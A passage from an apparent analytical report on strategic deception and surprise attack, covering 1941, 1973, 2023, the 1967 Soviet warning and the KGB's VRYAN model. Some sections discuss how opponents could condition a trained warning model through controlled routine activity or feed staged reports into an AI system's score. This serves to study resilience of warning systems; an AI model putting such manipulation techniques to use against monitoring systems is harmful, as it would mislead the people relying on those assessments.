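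Stalin's own officials made this easier. *Soviet Intelligence on the Eve of War, 1939-1941*, a thesis on the three agencies that reported to him, concludes that their combined reporting was muddled, conflicting and often easy to discount. Filipp Golikov, who took over military intelligence in July 1940, dismissed warnings of an invasion as British or German disinformation. HistoryNet reports that Stalin never saw some reports, and that others reached him only after someone had altered them to fit his belief that Hitler would defeat Britain first.

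The Germans attacked on 22 June. According to *The World Will Hold Its Breath*, a chapter of military history, they had taken every bridge on the border rivers from the Baltic to the eastern Carpathians before Moscow issued its first order to counterattack. They captured Soviet soldiers in their barracks and destroyed aircraft on the ground. History News Network reports that by 9 July, German forces west of Minsk had taken more than 287,000 prisoners.

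The ultimatum was probably the more useful of the two stories because it could explain any number of troops. A state masses an army whether it wants to extort concessions or invade. Once Stalin took extortion seriously, another fifty divisions were about as likely under either plan (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so they gave him little evidence of which he faced. The remaining test was whether an ultimatum arrived, but Germany did not need to send one, and until it came Stalin could believe he still had time.

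### Egypt, Syria and Israel, 1973

Israel relied on reservists to fight a major war, so it needed time to call them up. Copple describes an assumption that Egypt's preparations would give 48 hours of unmistakable warning. Israeli intelligence also had an informal checklist, known as "the Concept", of what Egypt would need before it attacked: long-range strike aircraft and enough Scud missiles to deter an Israeli counterattack deep into Egypt. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, paid particular attention to Egyptian airfields, because Egyptian doctrine called for starting a war with a bombing campaign against the enemy's air force. He thought Egypt could not carry out such a campaign before the winter of 1973.

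Egypt made the troop movements routine. From the late 1960s it held a yearly exercise, Tahrir, that simulated an attack on the Israeli line along the Suez Canal. About a week before the war it announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for that year's exercise, and on 4 October it publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Egypt did not need deception at its airfields. It had decided that it would lose too many aircraft in an opening air campaign, so it planned to send ground forces across the canal first and was never going to make the preparations that Zeira was waiting for.

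Syria, which had agreed to attack at the same time, massed its forces opposite the Golan Heights. Israeli intelligence attributed the buildup largely to Syrian nervousness after an air battle in September.

A false alarm had also made Israel reluctant to react. In May 1973 the chief of staff put the army on a costly alert because an Egyptian attack seemed possible, although Zeira thought it unlikely. No attack came, which made Zeira's judgement look sound. It is still unclear whether Egypt was bluffing or had postponed a real attack.

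In early October military intelligence again rated the probability of war as low. Israel's senior commanders realised only on 5 October that this was not another exercise, when additional infantry brigades and munitions were already on their way to the canal. Israel called up part of its reserves on the morning of 6 October, and Egypt and Syria attacked that afternoon. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war. Copple notes that Egypt only had to create enough doubt to stop Israel from calling up its reserves two days earlier, and never needed complete surprise.

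Conditioning of this kind makes an indicator less informative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large force gathers at the canal before every attack, but in only one of every hundred quiet autumns. A gathering is then 100 times as likely before an attack as in a quiet autumn, which is a likelihood ratio of 100. If Egypt gathers such a force for an exercise every autumn, the ratio falls to 1, and seeing the troops no longer helps Israel judge whether an attack is coming.

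This does not make the next exercise safe. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that something will happen for the first time on the next occasion by dividing 1 by the number of past occasions plus 2. After five harmless exercises, it gives a one-in-seven chance that the sixth is an attack. That is only a crude starting estimate, but it is far too high to ignore. If a program learned from a hundred satellite images, twenty from each exercise and all labelled "no attack followed", the same rule would give about 1 per cent. But the twenty images of each exercise record a single Egyptian decision not to attack, so the program would be counting each decision twenty times.

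### Hamas and Israel, 2023

Before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023, Israel had obtained a document, which it called Jericho Wall, that described the operation. Copple reports that fourteen months before the attack, officials in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service, dismissed it as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative". Israel could also watch how Hamas trained, whether it joined in fighting, and what its members did with their phones.

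Hamas made little effort to hide its training, and even published videos of fighters storming mock Israeli positions. But it stayed out of the fighting between Israel and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group in Gaza, in August 2022 and May 2023. It also seemed to want Gazans to keep their permits to work in Israel. On the night before the attack, dozens of Israeli SIM cards became active in Gaza. The Israeli army and Shin Bet, the internal security service, acknowledged this in February 2024 and said similar activations had occurred before.

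Israeli intelligence believed that Hamas could not carry out the plan and that fear of Israel's response would deter Hamas from trying. In Copple's view, the analysts failed to consider what Hamas thought it could gain. The army's inquiry, published in February 2025, also blamed a long-standing belief that Hamas did not want a major war. Commanders discussed the warning signs during the night but did not put the border on full alert. Hamas fired thousands of rockets and broke through the border barrier, and some of its fighters crossed by paraglider. The attackers killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

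It is hard to establish how much of this Hamas intended as deception. A source close to Hamas told Reuters soon afterwards that the restraint had been deliberate, but a group that has just achieved surprise has good reason to claim it planned everything. Hamas may instead have held back to save its strength. Earlier SIM card activations, like the Egyptian exercises, had made a warning sign look familiar. But if those activations came from rehearsals or abandoned attacks, they would have had this effect whether or not Hamas meant to lull anyone.

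### Deception under heavy surveillance

Satellites, drones and commercial imagery make it harder to hide an army now than in 1941 or 1973. Russia could not hide the force it gathered around Ukraine in 2021 and 2022. It said the troops were on exercise and announced in mid-February 2022 that some were going home, but this did not mislead the American and British intelligence services. The French and German governments doubted the American and British warning of an invasion. They lacked some of the secret sources behind it, but the disagreement was more about Putin's intentions than about where his troops were.

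Other attackers have achieved surprise even though their forces were visible. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) describes how Ukraine prepared its August 2024 incursion into Russia's Kursk region on a front crowded with drones. Only a handful of senior officers knew the plan. Units moved to the area under the pretence of training or exchanging equipment, and Ukraine spread the story that it could not mount an offensive before 2025. Ukraine had already made small raids there, and Russia had long been rumoured to be considering an offensive in the area, so Russian observers had other ways to explain the troops' presence. Ukraine also used electronic warfare to disrupt Russian communications and surveillance.

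In 1991, before the American-led coalition attacked from the desert to the west, Iraqi observers noticed fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent camps there. Their commanders dismissed these as routine rotations or exercises because they expected an assault on Kuwait from the south and the sea. The coalition had encouraged that belief with inflatable decoys, false radio traffic and amphibious rehearsals.

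The American strike on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 used deception more narrowly, to hide where and when the bombers would hit, according to Small Wars Journal. Amateur flight trackers noticed some B-2 bombers flying west over the Pacific, but these were decoys, and the seven that carried out the strike flew east. Israel had already been bombing Iran for more than a week, so Iran knew that an American attack was possible, and the decoys could mislead it only about the details.

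### How often deception and surprise go together

Whaley tried to measure how often deception accompanies surprise. He collected every case he could find from 1914 to 1968 in which strategic surprise or deception opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. This gave him 68 cases from 16 wars. He added 47 examples of tactical surprise or deception and 53 operations that involved neither.

By his definitions, an operation involves deception only if the attacker intended to mislead the victim, so a victim's unaided misunderstanding does not count. It involves surprise if the victim did not predict the attack, whatever the attacker intended. Most of his tables cover 67 strategic cases because one more came too late to include.

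| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples | Victim's casualties for each attacker casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and deception | 49 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Surprise only | 11 | 19 | 2.0 |
| Deception only | 7 | 3 | 1.3 |
| Neither | excluded | excluded | 1.1 |

Whaley removed the most extreme results from the casualty figures, which combine strategic and tactical operations and include the 53 with neither surprise nor deception. The figures suggest that surprise is more effective when combined with deception. But attackers who use deception may also have better troops, better plans or more time to prepare, so deception may not account for the whole difference.

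Whaley found more or less specific warnings in every case, which fits the three attacks above, so secrecy was never complete. False alarms preceded 17 of 102 surprises (17 per cent) but only 3 of 61 operations without surprise (5 per cent). That fits the idea that false alarms dull a watcher's response, although most surprises happened without a preceding false alarm. About 44 per cent of the operations that had a deadline started late, so an analyst who loses faith in a source whenever a predicted date passes will discard many good sources.

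In the strategic cases, 49 of 56 deceptions came with surprise, a success rate of 88 per cent. The true rate is probably lower. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley explains that only six of the cases were already labelled as deception when he found them. About halfway through the research, he made it a rule to look closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. This is a sensible way to uncover hidden deceptions, but it will find successful ones more often than failed ones. If historians had overlooked another 50 failed strategic deceptions, the success rate would be 46 per cent.

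His choice of cases also makes deception look common. It appears in 84 per cent of the 67 strategic cases, but he included only cases that involved surprise or deception. Skeffington, in *Military Deception in Focus*, drew 40 historical battles at random and found deception in 30 to 53 per cent of them, compared with earlier estimates of over 80 per cent. Forty battles is a small sample, and many battles begin after both sides know that they are at war, but a random sample is still a better guide to how often armies deceive than cases chosen for surprise or deception.

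Whaley expected deception to become more important because he thought that sensors and computer-aided analysis were getting better at exposing military movements faster than armies were getting better at hiding them. An attacker who could no longer hide would have to mislead the people watching him. In his sample of land operations, surprise rose from 48 per cent in the First World War to 68 per cent in the Second, while deception rose from 26 to 60 per cent. The sample was not random, so the percentages mean little, but Kursk is the kind of operation he predicted.

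### Enemy deception or self-deception

Some scholars think the enemy gets too much credit for these failures. In her 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American analysts had many correct signals but could not separate them from the mass of irrelevant ones. The political scientist Richard Betts has argued that intelligence services often give warning, but surprise attacks succeed because leaders disbelieve it or hesitate to act.

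Defenders often make mistakes before an attack that the enemy did not plan. An hour before the first bombs fell on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu reported approaching aircraft. The officer on duty assumed that they were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. Japan had done nothing to make him think so. Similarly, Egypt did not persuade Zeira to watch airfields, and Germany did not appoint Golikov. Whaley's own data include eleven strategic surprises in which he found no deception.

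Japan deceived the Americans about where its aircraft carriers were. As Copple recounts, the fleet changed its call signs and then kept radio silence while stations on land transmitted false traffic. Edward Layton, a naval intelligence officer in Hawaii, assumed the carriers were still in home waters and did not treat their silence as a warning.

Whaley made his fullest case for enemy deception in a later book on the German invasion of the Soviet Union. According to *Book Reviews: Codeword Barbarossa*, he argued that Hitler achieved surprise through a deliberate campaign that masked his intentions. Other explanations blamed Soviet intelligence for incompetence or Stalin for ignoring it.

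The two explanations are easier to reconcile if the deceiver's aim is to make the victim deceive himself. Regens and Vandepeer (2023) argue in *Piercing the Veil of Darkness?* that deception operations try to do this. They cite Magruder's principle, a maxim from a CIA handbook, which holds that it is generally easier to maintain an opponent's existing belief than to change it. They also quote the historian Charles Cruickshank, who compared a perfect deception to a jigsaw puzzle. The deceiver lets the enemy find the pieces, apparently by accident, and the enemy trusts the picture more because he assembled it himself.

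Rommel used a small version of this method in Libya in January 1942. The British already assumed that he was on the defensive. He told neither the German nor the Italian high command that he was about to attack, knowing that Italian messages reached the British, and he spread a rumour that he meant to retreat. The British commander was sceptical enough to order more reconnaissance, which seemed to confirm the rumour, partly because Rommel's men were burning empty houses and blowing up hulks in the harbour. Extra reconnaissance helps a defender, but a deceiver who expects it can stage false evidence for it to find.

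The choice between the two explanations depends on what the victim would have believed if the enemy had not tried to mislead him. Stalin already doubted that Hitler would attack before defeating Britain, so he might have been surprised anyway. The ultimatum story let him keep that doubt after the build-up had become too large to dismiss. In 1973 Israel made its own mistake about the airfields, but Egypt also used the exercises and the release of reservists to mislead Israel. Israel's low opinion of Hamas may be enough to explain the surprise in October 2023. Existing beliefs seem to have mattered in all three cases, and the public evidence for deliberate deception is weakest for Hamas.

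It is hard to learn much more from case histories, because historians write far more about warnings that failed than about warnings that worked. Some correct warnings also look like false alarms, because an attacker who sees the victim mobilise may cancel. Israel's alert in May 1973 could have been one such warning. Hindsight also makes the correct reports stand out. Historians know that Lochner's informant had the right Sunday, but Stalin had also received reports giving many other dates.

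The cases also leave out the many exercises that armies were right to ignore. If Israel had mobilised for every Tahrir exercise, it would have been ready in 1973, but it would also have mobilised needlessly several times before then. Without a count of the exercises that no attack followed, nobody can use these histories to calculate where the threshold should have been or how likely a given deception is to work.

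### What would carry over to software

Conditioning seems likely to work on a trained model, as it did on Westmark's anomaly detector. An opponent who controls what the model observes, as Egypt controlled what observers saw at the canal, can shape its training data without breaking into any computer. Frequent retraining could make this easier, because each harmless exercise would soon become part of the model's baseline for normal activity. But a model that compared each exercise with the last in detail might do better than a tired analyst. It might detect more ammunition, or brigades that had stayed at home in previous years, though only if its designers collected such details and trained it not to treat every October build-up as the same event.

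Innocent explanations for military preparations would affect only some systems. A program that counts vehicles in satellite images does not process rumours, so a rumoured ultimatum could not lower its score. A language model that summarises diplomatic reports and news would process both the rumour and a public notice that 20,000 reservists had gone home. If the two systems were combined, these explanations could weaken the evidence from the images. Keeping a separate score based only on physical preparations might help an analyst see when reports and news alone have lowered the combined estimate.

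Some of the failure under Stalin came from people protecting their careers or a policy, and a model has no such motives. But it can still pick up an old belief from its training data or its designers. An Israeli model built in 1973 would have had few wars to learn from, and the most recent large one, in 1967, had begun with air strikes on airfields. The model might have given airfields as much weight as Zeira did. Attackers have good reason to depart from the last war's pattern, which may be the only one in a model's training data because there are so few real attacks to learn from.

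Whaley suggested a machine that would search military movements for patterns without human preconceptions, then compare those patterns with everything the enemy was capable of doing. Analysts would investigate the closest matches. Such a machine would probably have flagged the German army in June 1941, but it would also have flagged Egypt's Tahrir exercises every autumn. In Moscow, its report would have gone to Golikov, the head of military intelligence, who had dismissed warnings of a German attack as disinformation.

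## Historical cases: false warnings that moved states towards war

Historians know of far fewer deceptions that made an attack seem imminent than deceptions that hid a real one. The clearest example of a false warning that led to war came in May 1967, when the Soviet Union told Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria. War began just over three weeks later. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders knew the warning was false.

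### The Soviet report to Egypt, 1967

In April 1967 a dispute over an Israeli tractor in a demilitarised zone grew into an air battle between Israel and Syria. Egypt had a defence pact with Syria. On 13 May Egyptian diplomats in Moscow cabled home a warning from the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vladimir Semenov. According to *May 1967* (2017), a post by the editor of the Middle East Journal, Semenov said that Israel had built up its forces on the Syrian border and would attack by land and air between 17 and 21 May.

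Parker's *The June War Whose Conspiracy* puts the supposed Israeli force at ten to thirteen brigades, depending on the source. Parker considers the claim plausible because Israeli leaders had been saying publicly that they would retaliate if Syria kept sponsoring sabotage raids. Egypt already half expected an attack, so the report had to add little more than the size of the force and a date.

Ten brigades are hard to hide in a country as small as Israel, and Egypt could check for them. Egypt's chief of staff, Mohamed Fawzi, flew to Damascus on 14 May, looked at Syrian aerial photographs and found nothing unusual. United Nations observers saw no massed troops either. Israel's prime minister, Levi Eshkol, offered to let the Soviet ambassador inspect the border, but the ambassador declined.

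Egypt had started mobilising before Fawzi came back, and it continued after he reported. The Israeli historian Benny Morris believes that President Gamal Abdel Nasser knew the warning was false but still told Egyptians that Israeli troops were on Syria's border. Rival Arab governments had been mocking Nasser for sheltering behind the UN peacekeepers in Sinai, the desert between Egypt and Israel. Sending the army there answered them, and recalling it a few days later would have been humiliating. Fawzi came to doubt that the reported Israeli brigades were the main reason for the mobilisation.

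On 16 May Egypt asked the peacekeepers to leave their border posts. A week later it closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south. Israel had long said that closing the straits would be a cause for war.

### Why Israel struck first

Nobody had deceived Israel, which knew it had no such force on the Syrian border, but its intelligence service had made the opposite mistake and underestimated the risk of war. INSS (2018), an Israeli security research institute, recounts that the head of military intelligence, Aharon Yariv, thought Egypt was too deeply involved in a war in Yemen to want another. Israel also had a reassuring precedent from 1960, when Egypt moved its army into Sinai after similar tension on the Syrian border and caught Israel off guard, but no war followed.

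The closure of the straits made that precedent much less convincing. Egypt's military commander, Abdel Hakim Amer, had prepared a plan called Operation Dawn to bomb Israel's air force, ports and nuclear research centre. Nasser did not approve it because he was committed to letting Israel strike first. But Egypt's army would have looked much the same to Israel whether he had approved the plan or not.

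Israel waited for about three weeks, partly because of American pressure. *America was adamant Israel was not to pre-empt* (Ginor and Remez, 2017) describes a transcript of a meeting on 25 May between John Hadden, the CIA's station chief in Tel Aviv, and Meir Amit, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service. Hadden said that if Israel attacked, the United States would land forces on Egypt's side. Amit then flew to Washington and came back believing that the Americans would no longer object. On 5 June Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground.

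Historians dispute whether this strike was preemptive. Israel feared an attack, but it also wanted the straits open and could not keep its reservists away from their jobs indefinitely. Even if fear was the main reason, Israel was not the state that had received the false report. Egypt had mobilised after being warned about troops that did not exist, and Israel then attacked because of Egypt's mobilisation.

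This is close to Baliga and Sjöström's model, in which a provocateur makes one leader more aggressive and the other reacts to a real change. Such provocation is hard to stop by checking the data that reaches a warning system. If Israel had used such a system in 1967, it could have authenticated every photograph of Sinai and still raised the alarm, because the photographs would have shown a real mobilisation. To discount them, the system would have had to infer why Egypt was mobilising and whether Nasser would stop there.

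### What the Soviet Union wanted

If the Soviet leaders believed the report, they misled an ally by mistake. They may instead have lied to prevent a war, by getting Egypt to deter Israel from attacking Syria. The report was a deliberate attempt to start a war only if they wanted Israel to strike.

Both sides of this dispute rely on a speech of 20 June 1967, in which the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, defended his handling of the crisis to the Communist Party's Central Committee. A Polish version survives as Brezhnev (1967), *On Soviet Policy Following the Israeli Aggression in the Middle East*. The speech is evidence of miscalculation, according to a commentary from the Wilson Center, an American research institute. On this view, the Kremlin suspected throughout April and May that Israel was planning to attack Syria, did not intend to incite a war, and then could not control its Arab allies.

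In *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967*, Ginor (2003) argues that the Soviet warning was deliberate disinformation, approved at the highest level. She thinks Moscow expected Egypt's response to provoke an Israeli strike, which would cast Israel as the aggressor and justify Soviet military intervention. The Wilson Center's *New Evidence on the Origins of the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* explains that she relies partly on Brezhnev's account of how the leadership decided to send the warning, though he still maintained that it was true.

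A decision by top leaders to send the warning fits either account, since they would have approved it whether they believed that Israel was about to attack or had made the story up. Brezhnev's insistence that the report was true is also weak evidence, because he was defending himself after a disaster.

The events of the war count against the more elaborate plan. Moscow would have had to foresee that Nasser would remove the peacekeepers and close the straits, that Israel would lose patience, and that Soviet forces could then step in. On the last day of the war, the Soviet Union threatened to intervene, but it never did. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* reports that Egyptian sources suggest the war surprised Moscow. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the June 1967 Six Day War* also rejects the idea that Moscow meant to start a war, although the book's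 description calls the report false and attributes Soviet involvement to a wish for status.

Ginor and Remez have continued to defend the theory. The abstract of *Too Little, Too Late*, a later article on the CIA's role, says that the American documents available until recently contained no evidence that US intelligence had detected such a plan, but that a newly declassified report seems to show awareness of major parts of the Soviet operation. That would be evidence of Soviet military preparations, which a state might also make to protect its allies. The false warning seems more likely to have been an honest mistake or a lie meant to deter Israel than part of a plan for war. It would have been just as dangerous in either case, because Egypt responded to it and Israel responded to Egypt.

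### Czechoslovakia's mobilisation, May 1938

In the spring of 1938, Germany had just annexed Austria, and Czechoslovakia had good reason to think it was next. On the evening of 20 May, its government called up part of its reserves after reports that German troops were moving towards the border. Hermann (2011), in *Vom „Anschluß“ Österreichs zur Maikrise*, puts the call-up at one year's class of ordinary reservists and five classes of specialists. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Chronicle of the Munich Agreement* puts the total at 180,000 people.

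Britain and France warned Germany not to attack. Time's *Second Sarajevo*, a news report from that month, describes British ambassador Neville Henderson hurrying to the German Foreign Office to protest against any use of force. British military attachés drove through the border districts and found no invasion force. By 23 May the immediate alarm was over.

Historians have never settled what caused it. Rumours of German troop movements had circulated for weeks, and Germany had denied them each time. On 21 May the German high command said it had no concentrations in Silesia or Lower Austria apart from peacetime exercises. Hermann points out that this does not mean no troops moved. She lists four historians who accept that there were real movements near the border, but says most do not. Troops were certainly travelling between Germany and newly annexed Austria, so an observer could have made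 an honest mistake. The Czechoslovak general staff added to the confusion by giving the German military attaché three different reasons for the call-up: an exercise, the need to restore order in the border region, and protection against a German attack.

If somebody did invent the reports, one suspect is Paul Thümmel, a German intelligence officer secretly working for Czechoslovakia. The historian Igor Lukes ruled him out in a 1996 book and speculated that the reports came from a Soviet source that wanted a war between Germany and the Western powers. Lukes (2010), in *Stalinova politika do Češkoslovaške v letih 1938-1939*, uses archives from Prague to argue that the Kremlin hoped France and Britain would be drawn into a conflict with Germany while the Soviet Union stayed free to choose. That would be a motive for Stalin, but it doesn't connect him to the reports. Others have suspected people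 in Prague of exaggerating what they knew to win Western support.

The false alarm made a real attack more likely. Foreign newspapers wrote that Hitler had backed down, which infuriated him. A draft invasion plan from 20 May had said he did not intend to attack Czechoslovakia in the near future without provocation. The version he signed on 30 May called the decision to destroy the country unalterable, and the army had to be ready by 1 October. He might have reached the same decision anyway, since Goebbels, his propaganda minister, was already writing in his diary during the crisis that Hitler meant to act soon.

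### The Dutch war scare, January 1939

Eight months later, London received false reports that Germany would invade the Netherlands in February and use Dutch airfields to bomb Britain. Historians usually trace them to Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, who had turned against Hitler's plans for war. He apparently wanted to frighten Britain into standing up to Germany. Some historians suspect that French intelligence encouraged the same rumours, because France badly wanted a British army on the Continent.

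The reports changed British policy within weeks. Neville Chamberlain's government had planned to send very few troops to Europe if war came. It now decided to treat a German attack on the Netherlands as a cause for war and agreed to detailed military talks with France. On 6 February Chamberlain told Parliament that any threat to France's vital interests would bring immediate British help. Later that month his government agreed to equip a larger army for service on the Continent.

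The fabricated report probably left Britain better prepared. Germany did invade the Netherlands in May 1940, so the report was wrong about the date and the plan but right about the general danger. An analyst who judged sources only by their results might have given this one some credit.

Egypt and Czechoslovakia responded to these warnings by mobilising, and Britain responded by making promises and buying equipment, but none of the three bombed anyone. Their responses were easier to provoke than a first strike because the threshold for them is lower. The other side can also see such steps, as Israel saw the Egyptian army in Sinai and Hitler saw Czechoslovakia's call-up.

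### Faked attacks as a pretext

Two better-known fabrications from 1939 belong in a different category. On the evening of 31 August, SS men posing as Poles seized a German radio station at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border, and broadcast a short anti-German message in Polish. They left behind the body of Franciszek Honiok, a local man the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Hitler had already ordered the invasion of Poland, which began the next morning.

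On 26 November 1939, shells fell on the Soviet village of Mainila, near Finland, and Moscow claimed that Finnish artillery had killed four of its soldiers. Finland replied that it had no guns within range and proposed a joint investigation. The Soviet Union renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty and invaded on 30 November. Most historians believe that Soviet guns fired the shells.

Hitler and Stalin had already decided to go to war and needed only a pretext, so neither case shows that fake evidence can push an unwilling government into a first strike. Counting them as deceptions that provoked war would make provocation look more effective than it has been.

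A government that wanted war could feed staged reports into its own AI warning system and publish the resulting score as if it were an independent judgement. Outsiders who saw only the score would not know whether the government or a foreign enemy had planted the reports.

### How rare preemptive wars are

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found that fear of imminent attack is rarely the main cause of war, contrary to common belief. He examined 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and counted a war as preemptive if it broke out primarily because the attacker expected to be attacked in the short term. Only three, or about 4 per cent, met this definition: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and the Six-Day War that Israel began in June 1967. Reiter argued that even in these three the attackers had other important motives.

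*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* gives a much higher figure, largely because it counts preemptive and preventive wars together. It examines 79 major wars between states since the Napoleonic Wars, and its best estimate is that 29 per cent, or about 23, were of either type.

False evidence can also contribute to preventive wars. Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, an Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball invented an account of mobile biological-weapons laboratories, and the United States used it in its public case for war. He later said he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein. The American government had several other reasons for invading, so his lie may have made little difference to the decision.

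Reiter's count supports an argument that deception meant to provoke an attack seldom works. If faked indicators could easily push a frightened government into striking first, the record should contain wars that began that way. None of the three wars he counts is a clear example. A false report preceded the Six-Day War, but the state that received it did not strike first. The Soviet war scare of 1983 also passed without an attack.

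The success rate of provocation cannot be calculated from a list of wars, however, because the list leaves out failed attempts. Rival powers may have tried it very rarely, since few would gain from being attacked. Suppose there had been only five serious attempts since 1816, each with a 45 per cent chance of success. All five would still fail about one time in twenty. The record is therefore consistent with provocation rarely working, but also with it working fairly often and rarely being tried.

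### Whether faster decisions would change the record

A second objection is that provocation may have failed because people were slow and sceptical. Leaders waited for more reports, argued with their advisers and sent somebody to look. A system that produces a confident recommendation within hours might remove that delay and scepticism.

Delay could matter because it gives people time to expose a fake. As a rough illustration, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance each day that somebody exposes it. The fake then has a 90 per cent chance of lasting one day and an 11 per cent chance of lasting three weeks, which is about how long Israel waited in 1967. A government that decided in one day instead of three weeks would make the fake about eight times as likely to survive until the decision.

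The crisis of May 1938 fits this reasoning, because the alarm faded within days once inspectors found no invasion force. Egypt in 1967 does not fit, because Fawzi found within about a day that the warning was false, yet his government kept mobilising. Time to check a warning helps only if the result can still change the decision, so the check has to happen before the army moves.

Satellites and image-recognition software could now search a border for ten brigades within hours, weather permitting, and a government could publish the pictures. An AI system that compared Semenov's report with recent images would probably have flagged it as doubtful before Egypt mobilised. This kind of check works best against claims about large forces in the open. Satellite images might not help disprove a forged order or a report of a secret decision.

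Reiter attributes the rarity of preemption more to politics than to delay. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies it needs. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, had good evidence that an attack was coming that day, but she rejected a preemptive air strike, largely because she feared losing American support. A faster computer would not have removed that fear. Such fears might weaken if leaders came to think that a machine's assessment would convince their allies, but nobody knows yet whether it would.

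The historical record therefore gives some reason to think that it is hard to trick a government into a first strike while people make the decision and have to answer to allies. It is much less reassuring about alerts and mobilisations, which false reports have already set off. A government might let software order those steps automatically because they seem harmless and easy to reverse. Egypt's mobilisation in May 1967 probably looked that way in its first few days. If Egypt and Israel had both automated their responses, there might have been much less than three weeks to stop the escalation.

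## Warning systems in service, from the KGB's computer model to 2026

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union watched for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States in two ways. The KGB, its main intelligence service, ran a computer model that compared the strength of the two countries, and KGB officers abroad looked for signs that Western governments were preparing the attack. The effort was called RYAN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise". The surviving documents use both names loosely, so here VRYAN means the computer model and RYAN means the search for signs.

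No evidence has emerged that the United States was planning such an attack, so RYAN mostly shows how a warning system behaves when no attack is coming. It ran from 1981 until at least April 1989, and some of its paperwork survives in East German archives.

### The VRYAN model

Most of what is public about the KGB's computer model comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The Board relied on informants and did not have the individual data inside the model.

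The KGB developed the VRYAN computer model in the mid-1970s. It held about 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly covered the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data, and the state planning committee supplied classified figures on the Soviet budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program calculated a score for Soviet power relative to American power, which was fixed at 100.

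The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at a score of 60, but preferred 70 for a margin of safety. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The experts regarded 40 as the critical level, below which the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

The review also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a preemptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below 40. Declassifiers appear to have blacked out who said this. The Board found no sign that anyone had linked the model to military plans, or that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, had made contingency plans based on the model's results.

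VRYAN measured relative strength, not imminence. A low score implied danger only because KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. More data on steel or warheads could not test that assumption. The United States had not attacked in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons, which was some evidence against the assumption. A Soviet strike in response to a score of 39 would have been preventive, although the review uses the word "preemptive", because the score did not indicate that an attack was days away.

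This made the model hard to trigger with the tricks that worked on Westmark's software. A forged order cancelling leave would have been one item among 40,000. For the score to fall from 45 to 40, American power had to grow by 12.5 per cent while Soviet power stayed the same. Exaggerating a new weapon's capabilities would have worked better. If Moscow had believed the claims, the score would have dropped, even if the United States meant only to deter an attack or gain an advantage in arms talks.

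The Politburo had some reason to trust the model. In the late 1970s, the KGB had told the Politburo that the balance of power had become too complicated to assess without a computer model. Almost all the top leaders had trained as engineers, and the Board suspected that the program appealed to them because it seemed to put scientific numbers on a confusing situation. But the Board could not establish how much the scores influenced Politburo thinking.

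*A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a monograph for the CIA's historical centre, describes a KGB computer estimate from early 1981 that the Soviet Union was in effect losing the Cold War. The model was probably right about the trend, since the Soviet Union no longer existed ten years later even though nobody had attacked it.

### The list of signs

Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced RYAN at a closed conference in May 1981, a few months after that estimate. The first instructions reached KGB stations abroad in November. In February 1983 Moscow sent the London station a more urgent set, with seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks. These included finding out how much blood was in British blood banks and watching the places where officials would make nuclear decisions.

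The KGB kept adding to its list of warning signs. Its 1984 catalogue, *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack*, which it shared with East Germany, covers political, military, intelligence, civil-defence and economic preparations. Some entries describe steps that would be hard to fake, such as loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft that do not normally carry them. Others are everyday events in a capital city, including an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and senior people leaving a dinner early.

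In *Forecasting Nuclear War*, Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published a large set of East German documents on the programme. By 1986 the catalogue had 292 indicators, and the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them to varying degrees. In his commentary, Fischer finds no sign that either service ranked the indicators or gave them numerical weights. The documents also give no minimum number of indicators that had to appear together before anyone would conclude that an attack was coming.

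With a list this long, some of the signs will nearly always be present. Suppose each of the 226 has a 5 per cent chance of appearing in a quiet week, independently of the others. An ordinary week would then produce about eleven signs of nuclear war, and a week with none would occur about once in 2,000 years. The watchers would need to know how many signs a normal week produced before they could call twenty alarming.

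Many of the signs would also appear if NATO, the Western military alliance, feared a Soviet attack. In either case, governments would put more guards on their buildings, cancel leave and call allies for urgent talks. The catalogue even includes Western press and television reports that Soviet policy was becoming more aggressive. Good agents at NATO headquarters gave the KGB and its East German partners detailed knowledge of the alliance's procedures for detecting a Soviet attack. The two services decided that NATO could use the same procedures to prepare its own attack, and so did not find this knowledge reassuring. A Soviet alert could therefore cause NATO to produce more of the signs that RYAN was designed to detect, much as in Schelling's model of two sides that fear each other.

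Fischer suspects that the KGB institute behind the list relied on what it knew about the German invasion of 1941. Some entries were also based on the assumption that the West would prepare for war as the Soviet bloc would, for instance by stockpiling oil and slaughtering many cattle. Such preparations suit a war between mass armies, but a surprise missile attack might require few of them, because about a third of American nuclear forces were always at high readiness.

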